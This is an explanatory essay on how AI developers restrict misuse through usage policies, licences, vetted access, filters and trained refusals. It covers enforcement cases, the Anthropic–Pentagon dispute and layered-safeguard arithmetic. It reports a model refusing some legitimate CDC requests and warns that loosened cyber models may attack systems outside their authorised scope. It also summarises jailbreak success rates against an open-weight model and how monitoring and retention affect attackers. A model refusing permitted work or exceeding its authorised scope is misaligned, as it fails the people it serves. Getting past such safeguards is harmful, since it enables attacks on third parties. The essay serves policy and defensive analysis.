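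In 2023, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them, Klyman reported in an earlier post with the same title. The figures came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they disclose. By May 2024, ten of 14 companies disclosed at least some general details about enforcement. Eight said whether users could appeal, and seven said whether they gave users reasons for enforcement. Google disclosed that it had never taken any action under its policy on generative AI. The 2023 and 2024 figures cover different groups of companies, so the improvement is hard to measure exactly.

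In the index's 2025 edition, the average overall transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. The researchers had revised their criteria, which may explain part of the fall. Companies were especially secretive about the use and effects of their models after release.

Developers have changed their policies since Klyman's study, often by adding exceptions or by focusing on a user's purpose instead of a whole subject. Google's December 2024 policy allows exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic work. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with narrower rules against deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters individually. OpenAI rewrote its policy a month later but kept its ban on political campaigning and lobbying.

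Large customers may also be subject to different rules from those in the published policy. Meta's rules for Llama prohibit military use, but in November 2024 the company allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use the models. Klyman warns that such private contracts can mislead regulators and the public about what a developer allows.

### Harm that no single answer contains

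Suppose a political consultant asks a model for a letter to a newspaper from a retired nurse who opposes a hospital's closure. A real nurse might ask for the same letter, and there is nothing wrong with writing it. The consultant then requests 400 more, signs each with a different invented name and sends them to newspapers across the country. Every letter expresses a mild and lawful opinion, and the deception happens only when the consultant signs and sends them, after the model has written the text.

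A filter or a trained refusal has little information to act on here. It could block all letters about hospitals, which would be absurd, or let them through. A usage policy can forbid the consultant from passing off one client's opinion as that of hundreds of people.

Surveillance is also hard to identify from a model's output. A journalist might make an ordinary request for a summary of someone's public posts before an interview. An employer could make the same request every night about each of 10,000 employees. Google's policy prohibits "tracking or monitoring people without their consent", but Google can't tell from a summary whether the person in it has consented.

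Other rules depend on what users do with the answers. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, barred users from automatically posting its model's text where more than 100 people might see it. Six developers in Klyman's study explicitly prohibited training other models on their models' outputs, and 16 had a broader ban on building competing services. The distillation campaigns against Claude broke a rule of this kind, though most of their requests looked innocent.

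Policies can also distinguish the security tester from the two criminals, at least in their wording. Anthropic's 2025 revision bans attacks on computer systems but permits searching for vulnerabilities with the system owner's agreement, which the tester has and the criminals don't. Unlike a filter, a rule can depend on a document the model never reads, such as this agreement. The provider can ask the tester for it later if the work looks suspicious.

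The provider still has to notice. Its logs may show 400 similar letters from one account, but they won't show where the letters went.

### Contracts for hosted models, licences for downloads

Someone who opens an account for a hosted model enters a contract with the provider by accepting its terms, which usually include the usage policy. The provider can sue a user who breaks the contract, but it rarely needs to because it can close the account without going to court.

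For downloaded weights, the rules come in a licence, which lets people copy and use the model on certain conditions. The legal theory is that the developer owns a copyright in the model, so anyone who breaks the conditions loses permission and infringes the copyright by copying the model further. Some licences, including BLOOM's, also require users to impose the same restrictions on anyone they pass the model to.

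Both kinds of document can shift responsibility from the developer to the user. Meta's Llama licences require users to protect the company against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. Klyman thinks this can work for companies but often puts the burden on the wrong person. A rule against generating material about self-harm may be appropriate for someone who wants to spread it, but it makes little sense for a person in distress who has turned to a chatbot for help.

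A cloud company that offers other developers' models has to handle several usage policies at once. Amazon's cloud service distributed models from seven of the developers in Klyman's study, including Amazon itself. Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the 127 restrictions. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies had built the separate checks needed to enforce such different rules.

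### Whether a licence can forbid a use

Many of these restrictions may be unenforceable in court. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that the main weakness is copyright. US copyright law protects only works by human authors. People write the code that trains a model, but an automated calculation produces the weights, and most of the model's answers also lack a human author. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users don't need the developer's permission to copy them, and breaking the licence does not infringe copyright.

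The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, since a contract doesn't require a copyright. But federal copyright law overrides some contract claims that would in effect create a private copyright (pre-emption). Henderson and Lemley think recent decisions have increased this risk for AI companies. They think computer misuse laws offer only limited help, and they consider bans on building competing models even weaker than bans on harmful uses. They point out that, when they wrote, developers had only suspended accounts for breaches of such terms, and none had sought damages or a court order.

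A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who gets the weights from a friend may never have seen the licence. According to another legal analysis cited by Klyman, licensees have no duty to enforce the restrictions against later recipients, and the developer can't sue those recipients itself.

Some case law supports developers. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a licence that limited the use of a database of telephone listings, even though it assumed that copyright didn't protect the listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court held that copyright law pre-empted a website's contractual ban on commercial copying of song lyrics, a restriction that closely resembled copyright. Copyright gives nobody a right against being stalked, so courts seem less likely to find a ban on using a model to stalk someone pre-empted than a ban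 on copying its answers to train a competitor.

Klyman replies that companies will probably comply even with a licence of doubtful validity, because they don't want to be the test case. He also expects many other users to follow the rules without any threat, because they have no interest in the prohibited content. Neither argument applies to a criminal with a downloaded model, who is already risking prison and won't be much deterred by a copyright claim.

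Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. They accept that weak licences leave developers with fewer tools against misuse, but argue that strong ones would let companies discourage honest research and restrict competition, and give them something like a copyright that no legislature had granted.

### Detection, ban and lawsuit

For hosted models, enforcement starts when the provider detects a possible breach through its filters, its logs or an outside report. The mildest response is a warning, which may be enough for someone who didn't know the rule, such as a small business that has automated its social media posts. A warning would alert a spy that the provider was watching, so in serious cases providers usually ban the user without warning them first.

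Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes one case of enforcement. In mid-September the company noticed suspicious activity, which it later attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the victims and the authorities.

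By then, the group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It had broken into a small number of them and taken data. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only a few important decisions. The bans ended the group's use of those accounts but couldn't recover the stolen data. Notifying the victims may have been more useful, since they could then look for the intruders and shut them out.

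In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials publicly denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names before the bans.

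Closing the accounts did not remove the articles or the forged documents. OpenAI found that the Iranian group's AI-written comments on social media had attracted little attention, so the ban came before those comments had much effect. The Russian campaign, however, had already prompted official denials.

Lawsuits are much rarer. Microsoft sued a group that used stolen customer credentials to access its hosted AI service and resold that access to people who made harmful images. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A court had already allowed it to seize a website that the group relied on. The case does little to resolve Henderson and Lemley's doubts, because Microsoft could rely on laws against computer intrusion and didn't have to prove that a usage policy was binding.

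### What makes a rule deter

Because a ban comes after the first harm, a policy is most useful if it deters people from breaking the rules at all. A simple calculation shows whom it is likely to deter. Let p be the chance that the provider detects a breach and penalises it, L the user's loss from the penalty and G the gain from the breach. Someone who considers only money will obey if

p × L > G

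The table uses invented numbers.

| User | Chance of a penalty (p) | Loss (L) | Expected loss (p × L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster with a $50 account | 30% | $50 | $15 |
| The same fraudster, certain to be caught | 100% | $50 | $50 |
| Company with a $1 million contract | 30% | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Company using downloaded weights, facing $1 million in damages | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

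If losing an account costs a fraudster $50 and the chance of losing it is 30%, any fraud worth more than $15 is worth trying. Better detection hardly helps, because even certain detection would raise that threshold only to $50. The provider would have to increase the loss, for example by using identity checks to make new accounts harder to get. The same 30% chance deters a company that would lose $1 million with its account from breaking the rules for anything less than $300,000.

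In the last row, the developer can't observe the use. The possible loss is just as large, but the company has almost no chance of being caught, so its expected loss is tiny. Henderson and Lemley's doubts reduce it further. If the developer has only a 50% chance of winning in court, the expected loss falls from $1,000 to $500.

Real decisions don't always follow this calculation. Some companies obey rules that nobody enforces, because an employee might report a breach or a customer might ask about it. State-backed spies may hardly care about the price of an account. There is little evidence on how many people usage policies deter. Klyman's view that policies can restrain companies but barely affect the average individual fits the calculation, though nobody has measured either effect.

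The same arithmetic can discourage useful work. Klyman gives the example of Meta's rules for Llama 2, which forbade uses related to heavy machinery if they risked injury. Meta didn't define "heavy machinery", so a robotics company might have broken the rule by using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. If such a company sees a 5% chance of losing $1 million over a project worth $40,000, its expected loss is $50,000, so it will drop the project even if Meta would never have objected.

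Safety researchers run a similar risk, because they test models by trying to get forbidden answers. A researcher whose whole project depends on one account has much more to lose from a ban than a fraudster with a $50 account. None of the seven major developers in one study fully exempted researchers from its policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to penalise such work disproportionately.

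### When the customer is stronger

The calculation assumes that the provider can hurt the customer more than the customer can hurt the provider. The reverse was true in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement's usage policy was looser than Anthropic's public one. It allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting AI kill without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls this policy "a purely contractual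 limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't see directly how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated, so a promise to stay within the law wouldn't protect Americans enough. He said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

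The department held that the law should limit what the military does and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Under Secretary Emil Michael accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in operations. He said the company had told him the department would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of the two rules. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the department in court. It accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but argues that a company embedded in military systems can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

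The objection is serious because an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone, and voters can't remove the supplier's executives. Even so, the department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, as Amodei had offered to help it do, but it wanted to go further.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

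Anthropic's sanction was to withhold its product, but the department had other suppliers, as Hegseth pointed out. The government's sanctions threatened Anthropic's sales to many other customers. Anthropic told the court that they could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against this. The contract was worth at most $200 million, so according to the deterrence calculation, Anthropic should have given in. Anthropic did not, and said the two limits were essential to its founding purpose.

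### Two courts, two answers

The government used two supply chain risk laws against Anthropic. According to Lawfare, one covers Defense Department contracts, while the other can reach all federal contracts. Only one earlier use of either law had been publicly reported. Anthropic challenged the government's use of both laws in separate courts on March 9.

Anthropic largely won the first case. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage and subversion by an adversary. The government initially argued that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but later dropped the claim. Anthropic had shown that it couldn't access, alter or shut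 down a model once the department had deployed it. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract a day after the designation, saying "we are very close here". She granted a permanent injunction but left the department free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work.

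The difference in the laws explains only part of the disagreement. The appeals court also found no violation of the Constitution, and it gave the department's judgement more weight. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it had contrasted the financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

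The majority worried mainly about the model, and less about the contract. It thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude's design so that it wouldn't perform tasks the department considered authorised. Such a change would turn a rule Anthropic couldn't enforce into a trained refusal, which would work without further action by the company.

This fear has some basis, since developers train their models to follow their policies. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem, and Lin saw no sign of malice. She pointed out that the department tests each new model before using it. Such tests can miss refusals that depend on the wording of a request, whichever company supplies the model. The government conceded in her court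 that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are hidden.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A bipartisan group of former US officials backed the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, DefenseScoop). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government.

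## The three mechanisms on one hosted model

The appeals court worried that Anthropic might turn a contractual limit into a trained refusal. The provider of an ordinary hosted model can use all three mechanisms and often tightens one so it can loosen another.

The table splits gating in two, because checks on users and filters on text rely on different information.

| | Gating: checks on users | Gating: filters | Trained refusals | Usage policy |
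|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on | Access to the model | Requests and answers | The model's own answers | The user's incentives |
| Information available | Identity, payment, employer, past activity | The exchange, sometimes with earlier ones or the model's internal activity | The conversation, plus anything the provider adds about the account | Logs, outside reports, documents the user supplies |
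| When it acts | Before the first request, and again if an account looks suspicious | During each exchange | While the model writes | Before a breach as a threat, afterwards as a penalty |
| Who can change it, and how fast | The provider; minutes to close an account, days or weeks to vet someone | The provider; often hours or days | The provider; usually weeks, because it means more training | The provider; a day to rewrite, longer if customers have negotiated terms |
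| Typical failure | A false or stolen identity | A disguised request, or a project split into harmless parts | Unfamiliar wording or a plausible excuse | Nobody notices the breach, or the offender doesn't mind a ban |
| Who bears the cost | Honest people who can't prove who they are | The provider, in computing; users whose work it blocks | Users with legitimate requests | Investigators, wrongly banned users and overcautious customers |

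The speeds are rough estimates. For example, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with weaker refusals for security work about a month after it released Sol to the general public.

### The tester and the criminal on the same service

Suppose the security tester and the criminal both open ordinary accounts and ask for the attack code. The provider learns little about their intentions from registration and an identity check, so the first useful check is an eligibility rule. The tester can show proof of employment and a client's written agreement, which the criminal would have to forge.

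If the service has no such rule, the filter gives the two identical requests the same score and blocks both or neither. If it lets them through, the model probably explains the flaw and the fix in general terms but declines to write the attack code, so neither person gets what they asked for.

The usage policy permits only the tester's work, but if both users get the code after all, the provider sees two accounts that made the same request. It would have to find out what each user did with the code before it could penalise the one who broke the policy.

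A provider that wants to serve the tester without serving the criminal therefore has to collect more facts from outside the conversation.

### Vetting in place of refusals

OpenAI has done this in stages. Its classifiers blocked vetted defenders less often under the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it described in May 2026. Many defenders were evidently still dissatisfied, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that defenders were still getting high refusal rates from leading models.

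OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) then announced two levels of access for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to separate models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and perform better at some specialised tasks.

The company measured how often each arrangement completed advanced requests, such as combining several exploits or getting round a login.

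| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol itself refused nearly all of them. To make the model useful for this work, OpenAI had to change which requests Sol refused.

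The jump from 2% to 95% seems to reflect fewer refusals much more than greater skill. Sol with Daybreak Blue beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on two tests, one on building browser exploits (at the test's standard length) and one on finding and reporting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on a third, on writing working exploits for known flaws. Like GLM-5.2, Sol worked on exploits in benchmark tasks but refused most direct requests for similar work.

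OpenAI replaces the missing refusals with identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations (formal statements by the customer). The Red models need separate approval, according to OpenAI's technical documentation page *Daybreak Red*. From September 1, individual Daybreak users also had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

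The attestations also strengthen the usage policy, because someone who has signed one under a real name has more to lose.

Vetting also changes the earlier calculation about whether to answer a dual-use request. If it cuts the share of malicious senders from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, refusing is better only if the harm from one criminal exceeds 9,999 times the benefit to one tester, instead of 99 times. Both shares are invented, and only good vetting would achieve a hundredfold reduction. A criminal who gets a Red account can use a model that completes 95% of advanced requests.

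Once a provider has weakened a model's refusals, criminals may misuse it, and the model itself may attack systems that the customer never authorised it to touch. OpenAI introduced a successor on November 5 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training puts a restriction back into the model, but it limits the targets instead of the type of work. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI still limited access at first to a small number of approved customers.

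A provider can also make refusals stricter when it trusts a user less. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests when an account appears high-risk. The same prompt can therefore get different answers from the same model, depending on what the provider knows or suspects about the user.

### Two layers and a hundred attempts

Most attempts to misuse a hosted model have to get past both the refusals and the filters. Suppose the refusals miss 20% of harmful attempts and the filters miss 10%. If the two fail independently, 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of harmful attempts get past both.

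But a request disguised as routine software maintenance could get past both the model's refusals and the filter for the same reason. In the worst case, the refusals miss every attempt that the filters miss, so 10% get through and the refusals add nothing.

A persistent criminal can also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the criminal has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

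Monitoring improves this, because a blocked attempt can cost the criminal the account. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and b the chance that a failed attempt leads to a permanent ban. Each attempt ends in success with probability s or in a ban with probability (1 − s) × b. Otherwise the criminal tries again. The chance of success before a ban is then

s / [s + (1 − s) × b]

With s at 2% and b at 5%, this is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.049), or about 29%. The table also shows the worst case, in which the layers fail together.

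| | Layers fail independently (2% per attempt) | Layers fail together (10% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% | 10% |
| 100 attempts, no bans | 87% | over 99.9% |
| One account, 5% chance of a ban after each failure | 29% | 69% |
| Six such accounts, one after another | 87% | 99.9% |

With six accounts, as in the last row, the criminal's chance of success is back at 87%, so much depends on the price of a new account. Success takes about three and a half accounts on average. At $50 each, that is roughly $170, a trivial sum for someone planning to break into a company. If each account requires a convincing false identity worth $5,000, the average cost is over $17,000, and many criminals would look for an easier method.

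In this example, either doubling the chance of a ban or halving the chance that an attempt succeeds lowers the 29% to about 17%. Better monitoring can therefore make up for a mediocre filter, provided that a ban keeps the person out.

Honest users also trigger filters. If each blocked request had a 5% chance of leading to a ban, whoever sent it, a security tester with 20 blocked requests would have a 64% chance of losing the account. Reviewers or an appeals process have to correct such mistakes. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but many users who don't appeal may also be innocent, and some of the overturned bans may date from before January.

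### What providers have measured

OpenAI describes its safeguards for Astra as layers of trained refusals, classifiers, detection after the fact and action against offenders. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusals' miss rate, as the term is used in the example, therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%.

Suppose a filter independently missed 10% of what remained. The combined miss rate would fall nearly fivefold, from 4.1% to 0.85%, but an attacker who could make 100 attempts without fear of a ban would still have a 57% chance of at least one success, down from 98%.

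The real improvement may also be smaller than the measured one. OpenAI explains in Astra's system card that its fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from automated attackers instructed to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training Astra, so Astra's good results don't come only from having seen the same attacks in training.

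Another test in the system card resembles the calculation above. Automated attackers converse with the model, adjust to its answers and try again. The model passes a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is more realistic than treating attempts as independent draws, because real attackers learn from failure. The 87% could therefore be too low, but it could also be too high, because someone who repeats the same failing idea 100 times may be no closer to an answer.

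Both jailbreak tests in the system card ran on the model without its production filters, so they measure only one layer. Multiplying their result by a filter's miss rate to estimate how many attempts get past both layers assumes that the model and filter fail independently. A provider can avoid that assumption by testing the layers together. In Anthropic's 2025 test on chemical weapons, filters raised the share of blocked jailbreak attempts from 14% to 95%, stopping about 94% of the attempts the model alone had let through.

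The Daybreak figures suggest that filters contribute much less. Adding them to Sol reduced completed requests from 2.0% to 1.5%, so they stopped only a quarter of the requests that got past the model's refusals. These were direct requests rather than jailbreaks, OpenAI may have meant to permit some of them, and a difference of half a percentage point could be due to chance. Even so, a filter that performs well on its own may add little if it mostly catches requests the model would refuse anyway.

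A layer can also be missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and outside vendors handled the vetting. The models would still have refused requests to the extent that they had been through safety training. In the example, switching off the filter raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 2% to 20% for everyone who uses that route. Testing the public service wouldn't reveal the gap.

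Evidence from actual misuse is more encouraging but harder to interpret. In the cases Anthropic (2026) reported from December 2025 to August 2026, the offenders used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. The safeguards may well have helped, but Fable had been public only since June, with a break of more than two weeks, and offenders may have preferred models with fewer restrictions.

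### Privacy and the price of monitoring

A provider can ban someone for repeated attempts only if it can link those attempts. Many business customers, however, had zero data retention arrangements, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers after processing them. Filters still check each exchange as it happens, but the provider can't later compare it with earlier ones.

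Anthropic's 30-day retention rule ended this option for its most capable models on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives an example of the repeated-attempt problem, an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Aleah Houze of OpenAI gave reporters a simpler example, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

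By the formula, if losing the logs reduced the chance of a ban after each failed attempt from 5% to 1%, the criminal's chance of success with one account would rise from 29% to 67%.

Logs can also protect customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some misuse involves stolen business credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour.

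The case against retention is also strong. Banks, hospitals and law firms send models information that they have promised or are legally required to protect. Some rules restrict who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, so even a careful reviewer at an AI company may not be allowed to read them. Customers may also have to notify their own clients and change contracts before another company can store the data. A thief could steal any stored conversation, or a court could demand it.

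Anthropic tried to reduce these risks. By default, none of its staff can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. It also says it doesn't train on business customers' data without permission. Despite these measures, customers who aren't allowed to share their data at all can't use the service.

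In August, Anthropic wrote that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which automated checks look for patterns across related exchanges. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a suspected problem, but not the conversation.

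On September 1, less than three months after the original policy, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. As of late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default, but eligible organisations could temporarily use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. The filters and the usage policy still applied, and Anthropic could withdraw the exception, including in response to misuse. The change is therefore narrower than the reversal described in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

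These designs address much of the privacy objection, but they leave more of the enforcement to the customer. Anthropic's system sends flags to the customer, whose staff review them. That should work well if an employee is misusing the model or a thief has the company's key, since the customer wants to stop both, but it works less well if the customer is the offender. It may also be harder to connect the parts of an attack spread across several companies if each company keeps its own records.

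OpenAI can still act on the signals it receives, but its staff can't read the conversation to see whether a flag was a mistake. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the relevant material. For a security firm flagged over legitimate exploit work, that could mean showing OpenAI the weaknesses in a client's systems to keep its account.

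## What remains of each mechanism under each form of release

A provider that stops storing its customers' conversations loses some information about them. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much more, because it no longer runs the server that holds the filters, logs and accounts. The table shows what remains of each mechanism as release widens, starting with approved customers because a model in internal use has no outside users to restrict.

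| Form of release | API gating | Trained refusals | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved customers | Complete: the provider vets customers, filters and logs requests, and can cut off access | In place, though the provider may loosen them for customers it trusts | Strong: customers are known and have a contract to lose |
| Public API | Filters, logs and account closures remain, but the provider knows little about most users | In place; users can attack them only through what they send | Deters people who value their accounts |
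| API with fine-tuning | As for a public API, plus checks on training examples and on the tuned model | Customers can weaken them, on purpose or by accident | As for a public API |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | None, unless a company hosts the model and adds its own | In the original weights, but anyone can remove them from a copy | Legal conditions, with no account to watch or close |
| Weights without use restrictions | None, unless a company hosts the model and adds its own | In the original weights, but anyone can remove them from a copy | None from the developer; the general law still applies |

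The first three rows differ by degree. The big change is from the third row to the fourth, where all three mechanisms weaken at once.

### From approved customers to the public

Anthropic restricts Mythos mainly by who the user is and Fable mainly by what the user asks. It had only about 200 Glasswing partners by June 2026, so it could know them all by name. It can't do that with hundreds of millions of users, so it relies more on filters for a public service.

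Opening a model to the public doesn't change its refusals, but many more people can look for wordings that get around them, and anyone who finds one can post it for others to use. The usage policy deters less because the typical user who breaks it risks losing an inexpensive account rather than a negotiated contract.

This step is reversible, though. Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from everyone in June 2026, then restored access to Mythos 5 only for approved organisations.

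### Fine-tuning on the provider's server

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version on them, and the customer uses that version through the API without receiving its weights. An insurance company might do this to teach a model its claims procedures.

This training can weaken refusals because they come from the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite research in which fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe. Several of those studies used fine-tuning APIs, so keeping the weights on a server doesn't prevent the problem. Harmless training examples can have this effect too, so the insurance company could make its model refuse less without intending to or noticing.

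The provider can still screen the examples before training, test the tuned model on harmful requests before deploying it, and delete the model if something goes wrong. It can also run its usual filters on the tuned model's requests and answers. Screening has the same weakness as filtering, since examples that each look innocent can be harmful in combination. Filters that read a model's internal activity may need adjusting for each tuned version, because tuning can change that activity.

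In the two-layer example, which uses invented numbers, refusals missed 20% of harmful attempts and filters missed 10%, so 2% got past both. If a criminal tunes the refusals away, blocking depends on the filters alone, and 10% get through. With a 5% chance of a ban after each failed attempt, the criminal's chance of success with one account rises from 29% to 69%. To bring it back to 29%, the provider would need filters that miss only 2% of harmful attempts instead of 10%.

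### When the weights are public

Casper and colleagues think publishing a filter with a model is valuable, even though users can switch it off. The developer of a published model has no user accounts or logs to check.

Publication is also permanent. After an update to the hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company. OpenAI could not have rolled back that model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models.

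Publishing a model also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a harmful answer. One person may alter the model, a second may combine it with other software, and a third may offer the result to the public from another country. The developer can enforce a usage policy only against someone it can identify, and it may not know that any of these people exist.

The next table applies the same invented numbers to the different forms of release. "Success" means the model tries to help, whether or not its code works.

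| | What the criminal has to get past | Success per attempt | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Refusals and filters | 2% | 29% before a ban |
| API with fine-tuning, refusals tuned away | Filters | 10% | 69% before a ban |
| Downloaded weights, refusals intact | Refusals | 20% | 89% within ten attempts |
| Downloaded weights, refusals removed | Nothing | 100% | 100% |

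In the third row, refusals still stop four in five attempts, but no one tracks how many attempts the criminal makes. The ten attempts might be less independent than this calculation assumes, but the criminal can make as many as they like.

### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

In late August 2026, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model has 320 billion weights and an MIT licence, a standard software licence that sets no limits on use.

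A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3, which refuses if someone openly asks it to attack a critical system. Anthropic tried three ways around this refusal in a simulated environment, 50 times each. The first used only text that any customer of a hosted model could send, and GLM-5.3 complied 64% of the time. The second and third required kinds of control that Claude's API doesn't give customers, and GLM-5.3 complied 92% and 100% of the time, respectively.

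With 50 runs, the true rate behind the 64% could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 76%. The other two results are less uncertain.

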